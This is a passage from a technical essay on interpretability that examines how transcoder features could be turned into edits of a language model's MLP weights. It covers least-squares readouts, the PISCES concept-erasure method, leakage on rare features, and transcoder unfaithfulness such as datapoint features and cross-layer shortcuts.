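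In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated contexts. One is prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other is prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A transcoder could give the two contexts separate features with similar decoder directions. Editing this neuron's column to remove the password-cracking feature would then also weaken the answer about the Gospel.

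### Where a one-column edit falls short

A high AUC does not guarantee a low U, because AUC only measures whether the neuron is more active on tokens where the feature fires than on other tokens. A one-column edit also has to add the right amount, and it adds something on every token where the neuron is active, even if the feature doesn't fire there.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features fire about a third as often as their neurons. A simple model gives an idea of how much this affects the edit. Suppose the neuron's activation, when it is active, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and that the feature is the part above 1.1:

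z = ReLU(h_j − 1.1)

The feature then fires on a third of the inputs that activate the neuron. Least squares gives α ≈ 0.52. At h_j = 1, where the feature is inactive, the edit still adds 0.52 δ, and at h_j = 5 it adds 2.6 δ instead of 3.9 δ. The edit therefore misses about a fifth of the squared target (U ≈ 0.20), even though the neuron determines the feature's activation exactly.

Gated layers make this worse because their neurons can also have negative activations. When the gate is open, the neuron's activation takes the sign of the second factor, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* finds that strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common. It therefore treats each neuron as two units, one per sign. In Gemma 3 4B, a matched neuron typically has two features, one for each sign.

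W_out has only one column for both the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation. Suppose a feature equals the activation when it is positive and is zero otherwise. If the two sides have the same mean square, then c² = 1/2, so α and U are both 1/2. Removing the feature this way halves the column, so half of the target feature remains and the unrelated feature on the negative side is also halved. Adding the threshold from the previous example raises U to about 0.60. So a feature can match a neuron's weights very closely and still translate badly into an edit of that neuron's column.

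These figures depend on the assumed distributions. Some neurons are effectively one-sided, including the "John" neuron, whose gate is open only when its activation is negative. For others, the full least-squares update can use additional neurons to distinguish the two signs. A researcher who wants to remove both features can delete the column. Another option is to add a neuron, as in the last section, whose gate responds to the feature's own encoder direction.

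Leakage at weak activations may also do less harm than its frequency suggests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. This is only indirect support, because the experiment removed weak activations, whereas a column edit changes what they write.

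*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) offers more direct evidence that the range matters. Its method links concepts to ranges of a neuron's activation and intervenes only within the relevant range. This did much less damage to other concepts and to overall performance than masking the whole neuron. Editing a column of W_out cannot target one range, because the column multiplies weak and strong activations alike.

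### Whether neurons have single meanings

Until recently, most interpretability researchers would have expected few features to match neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and used sparse autoencoders to find better units. The usual explanation for this mismatch is superposition, where a model encodes each concept as a combination of neurons so that it can represent more concepts than it has neurons. On this view, r should have many sizeable entries for a typical feature. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still describes each neuron as contributing to several features in ways that depend on context.

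Several studies from 2026 disagree. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how models arrive at particular answers and found that neurons gave explanations as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Because each neuron has two poles, even on this account a single column usually serves two functions.

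Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 from the same model. Better tools explain part of the difference. But according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines "one meaning" too loosely and that several of the essay's example neurons still seem to have multiple meanings.

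Shone and Dunlap examine what a neuron contributes to the output rather than what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, editing one feature could still require changing dozens of columns. The number depends on whether a small set of neurons can predict the feature's activation, which none of these interpretability scores measures.

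### Do transcoders add anything to neurons?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also tests whether researchers need a transcoder at all. It replaces the full layer with only its most active neurons on each token, typically 32 to 128. Without correction, these neurons reconstruct the output of Gemma 3 4B's layers very poorly. With one trained linear correction per layer, the model's predictions stay closer to the original than with a transcoder, although the transcoder still reproduces the layer's output vector more accurately. Much of what a transcoder learns may therefore have little effect on the model's behaviour.

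Individual neurons also did slightly better than individual features across 113 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or code. On Gemma 3 4B, the mean AUC was 0.854 for neurons and 0.832 for features. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the strongest activations of neurons and features about equally distinctive, but it rated neurons lower when the examples came from the whole activation range.

Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the paper checked whether the best feature and the best neuron had that pair in their strongest example. In Gemma 3 4B, 75.6% of the features did, and none of the neurons did. A feature for one word pair would therefore be a poor candidate for a one-column edit, but it would be useful for testing whether a combination of neurons can provide the precision that single neurons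 lack.

A more basic doubt about the remaining features is whether they reflect how the real MLP responds to its input. The paper compares how small input changes affect the output of the transcoder and of the real MLP. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the two patterns have a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron features alone give the same value, while all the other features together give only about 0.05.

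In TopK transcoders, features that don't match a neuron stay fairly close to their random starting point, with a median cosine of 0.48 between their encoder vectors before and after training. They are also less likely to reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different starting point. This pattern is weaker in JumpReLU transcoders. One with 262,000 features had about 67,000 that reappeared in a second run, of which at most 13,000 were neuron features. The others that reappeared did so too consistently to be accidents of initialisation, and the paper doesn't explain them.

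Some evidence suggests that neuron features affect the model's behavior. An earlier study had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found matching features for them in public transcoders, and removing those features' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Translating these features into an edit of a few columns of the original weights looks promising, although nobody has reported making the edit.

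### Features made from a few neurons

Some features fall between a single neuron and a diffuse mixture, combining a handful of neurons. For example, layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B has no dedicated "red" neuron. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", the layer activates three neurons that each respond to several things. The transcoder has cleaner "red" features, which mix two to four neurons.

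Combining neurons can cancel their unwanted meanings because those meanings differ from neuron to neuron. Suppose one neuron fires on "red" and "transparent", and another on "red" and "angry". Their sum is highest on "red" but still positive on the other two words. If a third neuron fires on "transparent" and "angry" but not "red", giving it a negative weight cancels those positive values. With all activations equal to 1, r = (1/2, 1/2, −1/2) makes r · h exactly 1 on "red" and 0 on the other two. The translation is then an edit of three columns. A search for neurons that fire with the feature could miss the third neuron, which the edit needs even though it doesn't fire on "red".

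Researchers can train transcoders to have more features of this kind. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* starts each encoder direction at the input direction of a random neuron, plus a little noise, before training as usual. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, this raises the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 from 11% to 92%. The decoder figures are almost the same, and the transcoder reaches a given loss sooner. The paper's further changes to training produce features that are sparse combinations of neurons and reduce reconstruction accuracy only slightly.

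A transcoder trained this way seems a sensible starting point for weight edits. But the similarity comes partly from the initialisation, so it is weaker evidence that the model itself uses these features. Either way, the test for editing is to fit r with a few neurons and measure U on held-out text.

### PISCES: editing columns through a sparse autoencoder

Another approach looks for the feature in the columns of W_out instead of in the activations. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in PISCES, a method that removes a concept such as Harry Potter or guns from a model's weights. PISCES is one of the closest published methods to a feature-based weight edit, though it uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the MLP's output instead of a transcoder.

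PISCES first finds the autoencoder features for the concept. It multiplies each feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, and keeps features whose highest or lowest scores go mainly to tokens related to the concept. A person then checks the selection.

Next, it applies the autoencoder's encoder to every column of W_out. The encoder was trained on whole MLP outputs, but those outputs are weighted sums of the columns, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that it can analyse the columns too. Each column w_j receives a coefficient m_jf for each concept feature f. Let M_f be the largest coefficient that any column in the layer has for feature f. PISCES selects the columns for which

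m_jf ≥ τ M_f

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. In each selected column, it replaces the coefficient with −μ M_f, where μ sets the strength of the edit. The decoder then turns the coefficients back into a vector, which overwrites the column.

Say M_f is 10, τ is 0.5 and μ is 2. PISCES selects a column with a coefficient of 6 and changes that coefficient to −20. It leaves a column with a coefficient of 4 unchanged. PISCES therefore reverses the feature's sign in the columns it edits, rather than just removing the feature from them. This reversal also counteracts some of what the unselected columns still write.

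Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested it on eleven concepts in two models, with about 50 questions per concept. They compared it with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, two closed-form methods for editing facts, and with RMU and ELM, which fine-tune the model to forget. RMU targets the model's internal representations, and ELM trains a low-rank update. They tuned each method over 100 settings. All scores are percentages of the unedited model's score. "Related topics" are questions about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter, and MMLU is a broad test of knowledge. For the last column, they fine-tuned the edited model on text about the concept that did not contain the answers, then asked the original questions again.

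| Model | Method | Concept (lower is better) | Related topics | MMLU | Concept after relearning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
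| | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES has the best score in every column, but some of the margins are too small to mean much. On Llama, RMU is within a point of it on the first three measures. PISCES is clearly better there at preventing relearning, since models edited with any other method recovered at least 93% of their original accuracy. On Gemma, MEMIT prevented relearning about as well as PISCES, but it also cut the model's MMLU score by over 40%, so some of that resistance may come from general damage to the model.

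The comparison with MEMIT and AlphaEdit needs some caution because those methods change individual facts. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, removing a concept with them requires listing every fact the model knows about it. The relearning results are more interesting for feature edits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested other unlearning methods on cybersecurity knowledge and found that most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. PISCES also left enough behind for Llama to recover to 65.4%, but changing the columns that write the concept evidently makes recovery harder.

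PISCES worked better when the features closely matched the concept. Across the eleven concepts on Gemma, a closer match was associated with lower accuracy on the concept after the edit (a correlation of −0.72). The method worked well for golf and baseball but less well for uranium, for which the autoencoder had no precise features. The model's MMLU score after the edit tended to be lower for concepts with more selected features (a correlation of −0.64).

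Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute the MMLU losses to reconstruction error, which builds up as the method rewrites more columns. If so, patching the difference should help here as it does for activations. Instead of overwriting w_j with the decoder's output, one would add only the change that the edit makes:

w_j + Σ_f (−μ M_f − m_jf) d_f

where the sum runs over the features selected for that column. Any part of the column that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct then stays in place. Broader concepts may also need more features and overlap with more of the knowledge that MMLU tests, in which case patching would recover only part of the loss.

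PISCES can be written as a low-rank update of W_out with one term d_f r_fᵀ per feature. The entry of r_f for neuron j is −μ M_f − m_jf if neuron j's column is selected for feature f, and zero otherwise. The method chooses neurons by what they write, as *Steer2Edit* does, without checking when they fire. If a selected neuron fires on text unrelated to the concept, the edit also takes effect on that text.

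### Using a transcoder to decompose the columns

A transcoder cannot directly replace the autoencoder in PISCES, because its encoder takes the MLP's input, while the columns of W_out are components of the MLP's output. Only the transcoder's decoder directions are in the same space as those columns. Passing the columns through the encoder would not raise an error, since the vectors have the same length, but the resulting coefficients would be meaningless.

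The researcher therefore has to express each column in terms of decoder directions, by choosing coefficients a_j1, a_j2, … that minimise

‖w_j − Σ_i a_ji d_i‖² + λ Σ_i |a_ji|

The penalty on the second term keeps most coefficients at zero. It is needed because a transcoder has far more decoder directions than the space has dimensions, which usually leaves infinitely many ways to reproduce a column exactly.

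If the decomposition is accurate, substituting it into the layer's output gives

MLP(x) ≈ Σ_i (Σ_j a_ji h_j) d_i

Apart from constants, the transcoder's output is Σ_i z_i(x) d_i, but this does not imply that Σ_j a_ji h_j equals z_i(x). If they were equal, the coefficients of feature i would form a readout vector, and subtracting a_ji d_i from every column would remove the feature without any text sample.

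That conclusion does not follow, because two different sets of coefficients can give the same sum. In the two-neuron example, the transcoder has decoder directions w_1, w_2 and w_1 + w_2. The sparsest decomposition of the first column is w_1 alone, and that of the second column is w_2 alone. The third feature gets a coefficient of zero in both, so this method would remove nothing. Yet the third feature is the only one that fires on the input (1, 1), and least squares on the activations removes two thirds of it there.

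The decomposition takes little compute, so a researcher can still use it to shortlist neurons for the fit on real text, provided they also include some neurons chosen by their activations. When a feature corresponds to one or a few columns, the two methods should select mostly the same neurons.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) breaks neurons into parts without running any text through the model. Its method, ROTATE, relies on the observation that when a neuron encodes one coherent concept, its scores over the vocabulary have high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens score far from the rest. ROTATE optimises rotations to find parts of a neuron's weights with this property. Because these parts come from the weights themselves, they could help identify which component of a column to edit, but they have no activation function to determine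 when the edit should apply.

### Decomposing the weights from the start

Parameter decomposition removes the need for translation by looking for interpretable units in the weights to begin with. Some versions write a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

W = u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + u_3 v_3ᵀ + …

and train the pieces so that only a few are needed to reproduce the model's output on any given input. Deleting a piece means subtracting u_k v_kᵀ from W, which is already a rank-one edit.

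Like the other rank-one updates, the pieces have no threshold. But training can penalise any change in the output when a supposedly irrelevant piece is removed. Transcoder training doesn't measure the effect of changing the original matrix, so transcoder features need a separate fit and a separate check. However, the pieces may not correspond to a transcoder feature that the researcher already has in mind. A match would require v_kᵀh to follow z_i(x) and u_k to point along d_i, which the researcher can check with the same tests as for a single neuron.

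## Where the approximation error comes from

The unexplained share U measures how much of the target change T(x) a weight update fails to reproduce. But T(x) comes from the transcoder, which may not accurately represent how the layer works, so an update with a U of zero can still be a bad edit.

### Translation error and surrogate error

Let F(x) be the change in output that would really remove, rescale or rewrite the mechanism in the MLP that the feature stands for. The total error of an update ΔW is then

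ΔW h − F(x) = [ΔW h − T(x)] + [T(x) − F(x)]

The first bracket is the translation error and the second is the surrogate error. By the triangle inequality,

‖ΔW h − F(x)‖ ≤ ‖ΔW h − T(x)‖ + ‖T(x) − F(x)‖

Researchers can compute T(x) on any token, so the translation error is easy to measure. They know F(x) for certain only in toy models with hand-written weights. In a language model, they have to infer F(x) from experiments, and the MLP may have no mechanism that corresponds to the feature.

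Either error can be large while the other is zero. In the earlier example, the transcoder accounts for 8 of the 10 units that the MLP adds along d_i. An added ReLU neuron reproduces T(x) exactly, so there is no translation error, but the edit still misses the other 2 units.

The gated neuron from the last section, with one feature for each sign of its activation, is the opposite case. The transcoder can describe the neuron perfectly, so there is no surrogate error, but even the best edit of the neuron's column leaves half of the squared target unexplained.

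The errors can also cancel, as when projecting out the decoder direction removes the 2 units that the transcoder missed.

A high U can be evidence of surrogate error. Suppose the real mechanism belongs to W_out, so that F(x) = M h for some matrix M. Least squares can reproduce M h exactly, so any translation error comes from the part of the surrogate error that no weighted sum of neurons can reproduce. The total error is then, on average, no larger than the surrogate error.

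### Rare features and leaks

The readout r · h has no threshold of its own, and the cost of this depends heavily on how often the feature fires. Suppose it fires on a share p of tokens, always with the same activation, and let h̄ be the average hidden vector on those tokens. Substituting this into the least-squares solution gives

1 − U = p h̄ᵀ C⁻¹ h̄

The factor h̄ᵀ C⁻¹ h̄ measures how unusual h̄ is among the layer's hidden vectors. In the two-neuron example, it is 2 on the input (1, 1) and p is 1/3, so their product is the two thirds found earlier. For individual tokens, hᵀ C⁻¹ h averages exactly the number of neurons, which is 3,072 in GPT-2 small. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 needs a factor close to 10,000 for a near-perfect fit. Rare features therefore translate well only if their hidden vectors stand out from those that ordinary text produces.

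They are also harder to estimate. If the sample contains m firings and the layer has n neurons, noise in h̄ adds roughly p n/m to U, assuming hidden vectors vary about as much among the firing tokens as elsewhere. In the GPT-2 example, this noise adds about 0.1 with three firings and 0.0003 with a thousand. The 0.1 figure is too low if all three firings come from the same document.

The average error combines two problems that are better measured separately:

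U = U_fire + U_silent

U_fire = p E[(r · h − z_i)² | feature fires] / E[z_i²]

U_silent = (1 − p) E[(r · h)² | feature silent] / E[z_i²]

Let ℓ be the typical (root-mean-square) leak on silent tokens, as a fraction of the typical activation on firing tokens. Then

U_silent = ((1 − p)/p) ℓ²

For a feature that fires on one token in 10,000, a 1% leak makes U_silent about 1. An update that does nothing on the firing tokens has a U_fire of 1. Least squares weights these two errors equally, so the fit weakens the edit to reduce the leak.

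For most purposes, a leak is worse than a missed firing. If the update misses a firing, the model behaves there as it did before the edit. A leak changes text the edit was supposed to leave alone, and there is far more of that text. Leaks can also accumulate, because attention in later layers combines many tokens. If an attention head averages 400 tokens equally, independent leaks of 1% with random signs shrink to about 0.05%, but leaks with the same sign stay at 1%.

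Very small leaks may do almost no harm. For small changes, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions grows with the square of the change, so a leak half as large does about a quarter of the damage. Most of the harm could come from a few closely related contexts where the leak is much larger than average.

A researcher should therefore use two samples. A random sample of ordinary text gives the mean, typical size and 99.9th percentile of r · h on silent tokens. A second sample, of text found to activate the feature, gives the strength and accuracy of the edit on firing tokens. If the layer has an output bias, that bias can absorb the mean leak on silent tokens.

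An experiment by Paulo and Belrose shows how quickly small false-alarm rates add up. They asked a language model to predict each transcoder feature's activation from a written explanation of the feature. The transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 were active at a time. Even a predictor that correctly kept 99% of the silent features off would switch on about 320 by mistake. The real predictor kept only about 80% off, and using its raw predictions damaged the model more than setting the layer's output to zero. Rescaling the predictions to match the true distribution of activations removed most false alarms, but the loss was still about as high as with the output set to zero. A single edited feature can do far less damage than thousands of mispredicted ones, but it too is silent far more often than it fires.

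### How accurately transcoders imitate the layer

One way to measure surrogate error is to replace an MLP's output with the transcoder's and see how much the model's loss rises. Paulo and colleagues did this for several models, using sparse autoencoders and skip transcoders with 32 active features:

| Model | Sparse autoencoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.49% | 0.43% |
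| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.60% | 0.53% |

A plain transcoder for Pythia 160M raised the loss by 1.23%. Loss falls slowly during training, so a rise of around 1% can evidently represent a lot of training. In Paulo and Belrose's test, a very similar skip transcoder set Pythia 160M back to where it was a quarter of the way through training, though the two tests used different text and may not match exactly.

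Another measure is the share of the output that the transcoder fails to reconstruct. For the largest cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, this normalised error was about 11.5% on their 18-layer model, with an average of 88 active features, and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average of 235. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports 15% for a public skip transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B that keeps 32 features active. The files for that transcoder don't specify its activation function, and using plain ReLU instead of TopK raises the error to 99%, which makes the computed T(x) useless.

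Even 15% is a lot compared with one feature. If 32 features explain the other 85%, and their contributions are equally large and perpendicular, each accounts for about 2.7%. The unexplained part is then more than five times as large as any one feature's contribution. How much of it belongs to the feature being edited is a separate question. One way to find out is to check whether the transcoder's error, e(x), rises along d_i with the feature's activation:

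β = E[z_i e(x) · d_i] / (E[z_i²] ‖d_i‖²)

In the earlier example, where the transcoder accounts for 8 of 10 units, β is 0.25. Multiplying δ by 1 + β would recover the missing 2 units. A penalty on activations, combined with decoder directions of fixed length, tends to make β positive. In a fully trained TopK transcoder with no such penalty, β should be close to zero, because otherwise changing d_i would reduce the reconstruction error. Any missing part of the feature's effect must then be elsewhere, for example on tokens where the feature should activate but doesn't.

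### What a skip path hides

A transcoder with k active features responds to small changes in its input through a linear map of rank at most k. Paulo and colleagues point out that the corresponding map in a ReLU MLP has much higher rank. Adding a skip path with a full matrix W_skip reduces this mismatch. McDougall and colleagues explain that it also lets the transcoder model the linear parts of the layer without using features. Their team's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls skip connections "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for tracing circuits.

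The benefit for editing is less clear. Suppose the MLP adds 10 units along d_i to French text, of which the skip path supplies 4 and a "French" feature supplies 6. Removing the feature leaves the other 4 in place. This can happen even when the transcoder is perfectly accurate and β is zero, because the skip path correctly reproduces those 4 units.

To detect this, a researcher can compare the average of d_i · W_skip x on tokens where the feature fires with its average on other tokens. A large difference means the skip path carries part of the same signal. The researcher can subtract that part too, but has to use the feature's gate because the skip path has none. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders with and without skip paths, so a researcher can look for a similar feature in each and compare the two target changes.

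### Split, absorbed and missing features

A concept that seems simple to a person may be split across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found that each relevant feature was active on only some of them. The features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Removing one "say during" feature would therefore leave the others to produce the word.

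A more misleading problem is absorption, where a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles. From its strongest examples, it would look like a general "US cities" feature, and an edit based on it would work for Chicago but fail for New York.

Evidence on how common absorption is in transcoders is mixed. Paulo and colleagues tested whether features for a word's first letter fail to fire on particular words, and found similar rates for transcoders and sparse autoencoders, though the results were noisy. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that splitting and absorption did not appear in its transcoders by default. Either way, it is sensible to check the feature on a list of cases it should cover.

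A transcoder may have no feature for some of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled capitals and spelling. On the scrambled words, nearly everything in the resulting graph was transcoder error. A researcher who wanted to edit the model's recognition of such requests would have few features to translate into weight edits.

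Other features may not reappear when a transcoder is retrained, especially a larger one. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that increasing the size of a TopK transcoder from 32,000 features to a million raised the number of features that reappeared in a second run from about 9,800 to 22,000, but lowered their share of all feature activations from 29.6% to 13.7%. A feature from the larger transcoder is therefore less likely to describe something stable in the layer. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders trained from different random seeds for some settings, so a researcher can check whether a feature reappears before editing it.

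Finally, an accurate edit in one layer may have little effect because other layers perform the same computation. For a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. If one were removed, later layers could probably rebuild the signal from what remained. A researcher who checks only the final answer can't distinguish this redundancy in the model from an error in the edit.

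### Matching outputs by a different mechanism

A transcoder can also reproduce the layer's outputs by a different mechanism. Anthropic researcher Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, builds a small example where the layer's real mechanism is known. The layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate, using two ReLU neurons for each:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

In the basic version, each input coordinate is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns features that almost exactly match the layer's own neurons.

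Olah then makes one change to the data. A fixed input p, with 1 in its first three coordinates and 0 in the rest, appears in 5% of the examples. The layer stays the same and has no special treatment for p. It handles p with the same three neurons that process those coordinates in any other input. But the transcoder now learns a feature of the form

y += p · ReLU(λ p · x − b)

which fires on p and outputs p. Olah calls it a "datapoint feature". The features for the first three coordinates shift so that they no longer fire on p.

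The sparsity penalty favors the datapoint feature because it reduces the number of features that have to be active on p from three to one. This shortcut requires both repeated data and pressure to be sparse. In Olah's experiments, the strength of the effect depended on the product of the two.

The transcoder's output is still right, but it responds differently if the input changes slightly. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, shows the difference at p. For the first three coordinates it is

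```
Layer            Datapoint feature
1  0  0          λ  λ  λ
0  1  0          λ  λ  λ
0  0  1          λ  λ  λ
```

In the layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, raising any of the three inputs raises all three outputs.

Olah's proposed remedy is to add the mismatch to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Calculating the full Jacobians would take a lot of compute, but multiplying both Jacobians by random vectors and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average with much less. In the toy model, this penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the remaining features were still slightly off.

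Olah presents the note as preliminary and describes two difficulties. First, the transcoder can match the Jacobian spuriously by using features with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the Jacobian while barely activating. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable in a real model. If one feature uses ten neurons that also take part in other features, the Jacobian contains one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the others, and the transcoder should ideally ignore the small ones. Some mismatch is therefore expected, so the similarity of about 0.3 that *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured in Gemma 3 4B is harder to interpret.

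In the two-neuron example, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) is the same kind of datapoint feature, because the layer has no separate mechanism for the input (1, 1).

### Why weight edits are more exposed

The datapoint feature is fairly harmless as a description. It fires on p and writes p, which correctly accounts for the output, and the transcoder would correctly predict the layer's outputs on similar data.

An edit depends on what happens when one part is missing, which training on reconstruction never tests. A run-time edit that removes the datapoint feature sets the output on p to zero without changing the output on any other input. A weight edit has to change the layer's own neurons, which the layer also uses to process other inputs.

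The least-squares formula gives an idea of the damage. Take only the first three coordinates, let each be nonzero 10% of the time in ordinary examples, and suppose the feature contributes exactly p on the repeated input and nothing elsewhere. The best readout gives a weight of about 0.30 to each of the three neurons that p activates:

```
Input        Output before    Output after removal
(1, 1, 1)    (1, 1, 1)        (0.10, 0.10, 0.10)
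(1, 0, 0)    (1, 0, 0)        (0.70, −0.30, −0.30)
```

The layer no longer computes absolute values, even on inputs unrelated to p, although the translation is good by the usual measure (U is only about 0.10). This happened because the feature, though accurately translated, did not describe a real part of the layer.

This suggests a test that does not depend on the transcoder. A researcher can change the layer's input slightly on tokens where the feature fires and check whether the real MLP and the transcoder respond the same way along d_i. If their responses differ, a low U is not enough to justify the edit.

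### Shortcuts across layers

Cross-layer transcoders have more opportunities for such shortcuts. As described earlier, one of them reproduced a two-step logical circuit while skipping the second step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* attributes this to the sparsity penalty. The usual penalty joins all of a feature's decoder directions into one vector and grows with that vector's length. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers incurs only twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, since √4 = 2, whereas four separate features would incur four times the penalty. Once an early feature is active, using it to supply the later answers too adds less to the penalty than activating separate features for them.

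In the toy circuit, the transcoder learned eight working features that acted as a lookup table. Four detected the input combinations that make the final answer true, and the other four detected cases where one of the XORs is false.

Gemma 2 2B provides a less clear-cut example. The model has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In per-layer transcoders, features for lists of present-tense verbs contributed to this prediction, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. The same features also fired on lists of verbs in unrelated text. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its graph suggested that the model was just recalling the licence. An edit based on the per-layer account would change how the model handles verbs in many contexts, while one based on the cross-layer account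 would seem to affect only a memorised text. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the cross-layer account could still be correct.

In the LessWrong discussion of the work, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for inputs on which the toy transcoder and the model give different outputs. Lange, the study's first author, replied that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs, because two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

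For weight edits, the transcoder must compute its outputs the same way the original weights do, because two methods that agree on every input can give different results once edited. For example, removing one step from repeated addition gives a different wrong answer from removing one step of long multiplication.

According to the study, the most promising option is to penalize each layer's decoder direction separately, which would remove the discount. Another reader had already tried something similar on Qwen-3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. A per-layer transcoder avoids this shortcut but can still learn datapoint features.

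### When one output direction is not enough

The features discussed so far each write along one fixed direction, but some of what an MLP does may not have this form. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, gives the example of addition. Transcoders tend to split addition into many lookup features, such as one for "6 + 9 ends in 5", whereas the model may represent numbers geometrically and use a single transformation for many sums.

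Their alternative, called a MOLT, replaces features with gated linear maps:

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

The gate φ determines whether unit t is active and how strongly, much as a feature's activation does. But an active unit applies the matrix U_t V_t to the input x, so its output direction depends on x. A unit that rotates two coordinates by 90 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 0). A transcoder needs several features to approximate this rotation, and changing one feature's decoder direction affects only part of it.

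Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders with the same numbers of parameters on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the same number of active units, the smallest MOLTs had lower reconstruction error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In the 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were also substantially closer to the MLP's, while the transcoders' Jacobians matched it less closely as the transcoders grew. The work is preliminary, and the role of some units was hard to interpret.

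The least-squares method still works for editing such a unit. Removing unit t requires the target change −φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x, and the solution is

ΔW = −U_t V_t E[φ(e_t · x − b_t) x hᵀ] C⁻¹

This update can have a rank as high as the unit's, which ranged from 32 to 512 in the Claude experiments. A rank-one edit would capture only one direction of the transformation.

Gated MLPs suit these units well because a gated neuron multiplies a gate by a second linear function of x, as each rank-one part of a MOLT unit does. If v_k is row k of V_t and u_k is column k of U_t, a new neuron with gate row e_t, up row v_k and output column u_k approximately reproduces the k-th part, provided the layer's gate function resembles φ. A unit of rank 32 would need 32 new neurons. The bias b_t still causes the difficulty described earlier, but the second factor no longer has to equal 1, a requirement that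 was the main obstacle to adding an ordinary feature to a gated layer.

### Error across layers and repeated edits

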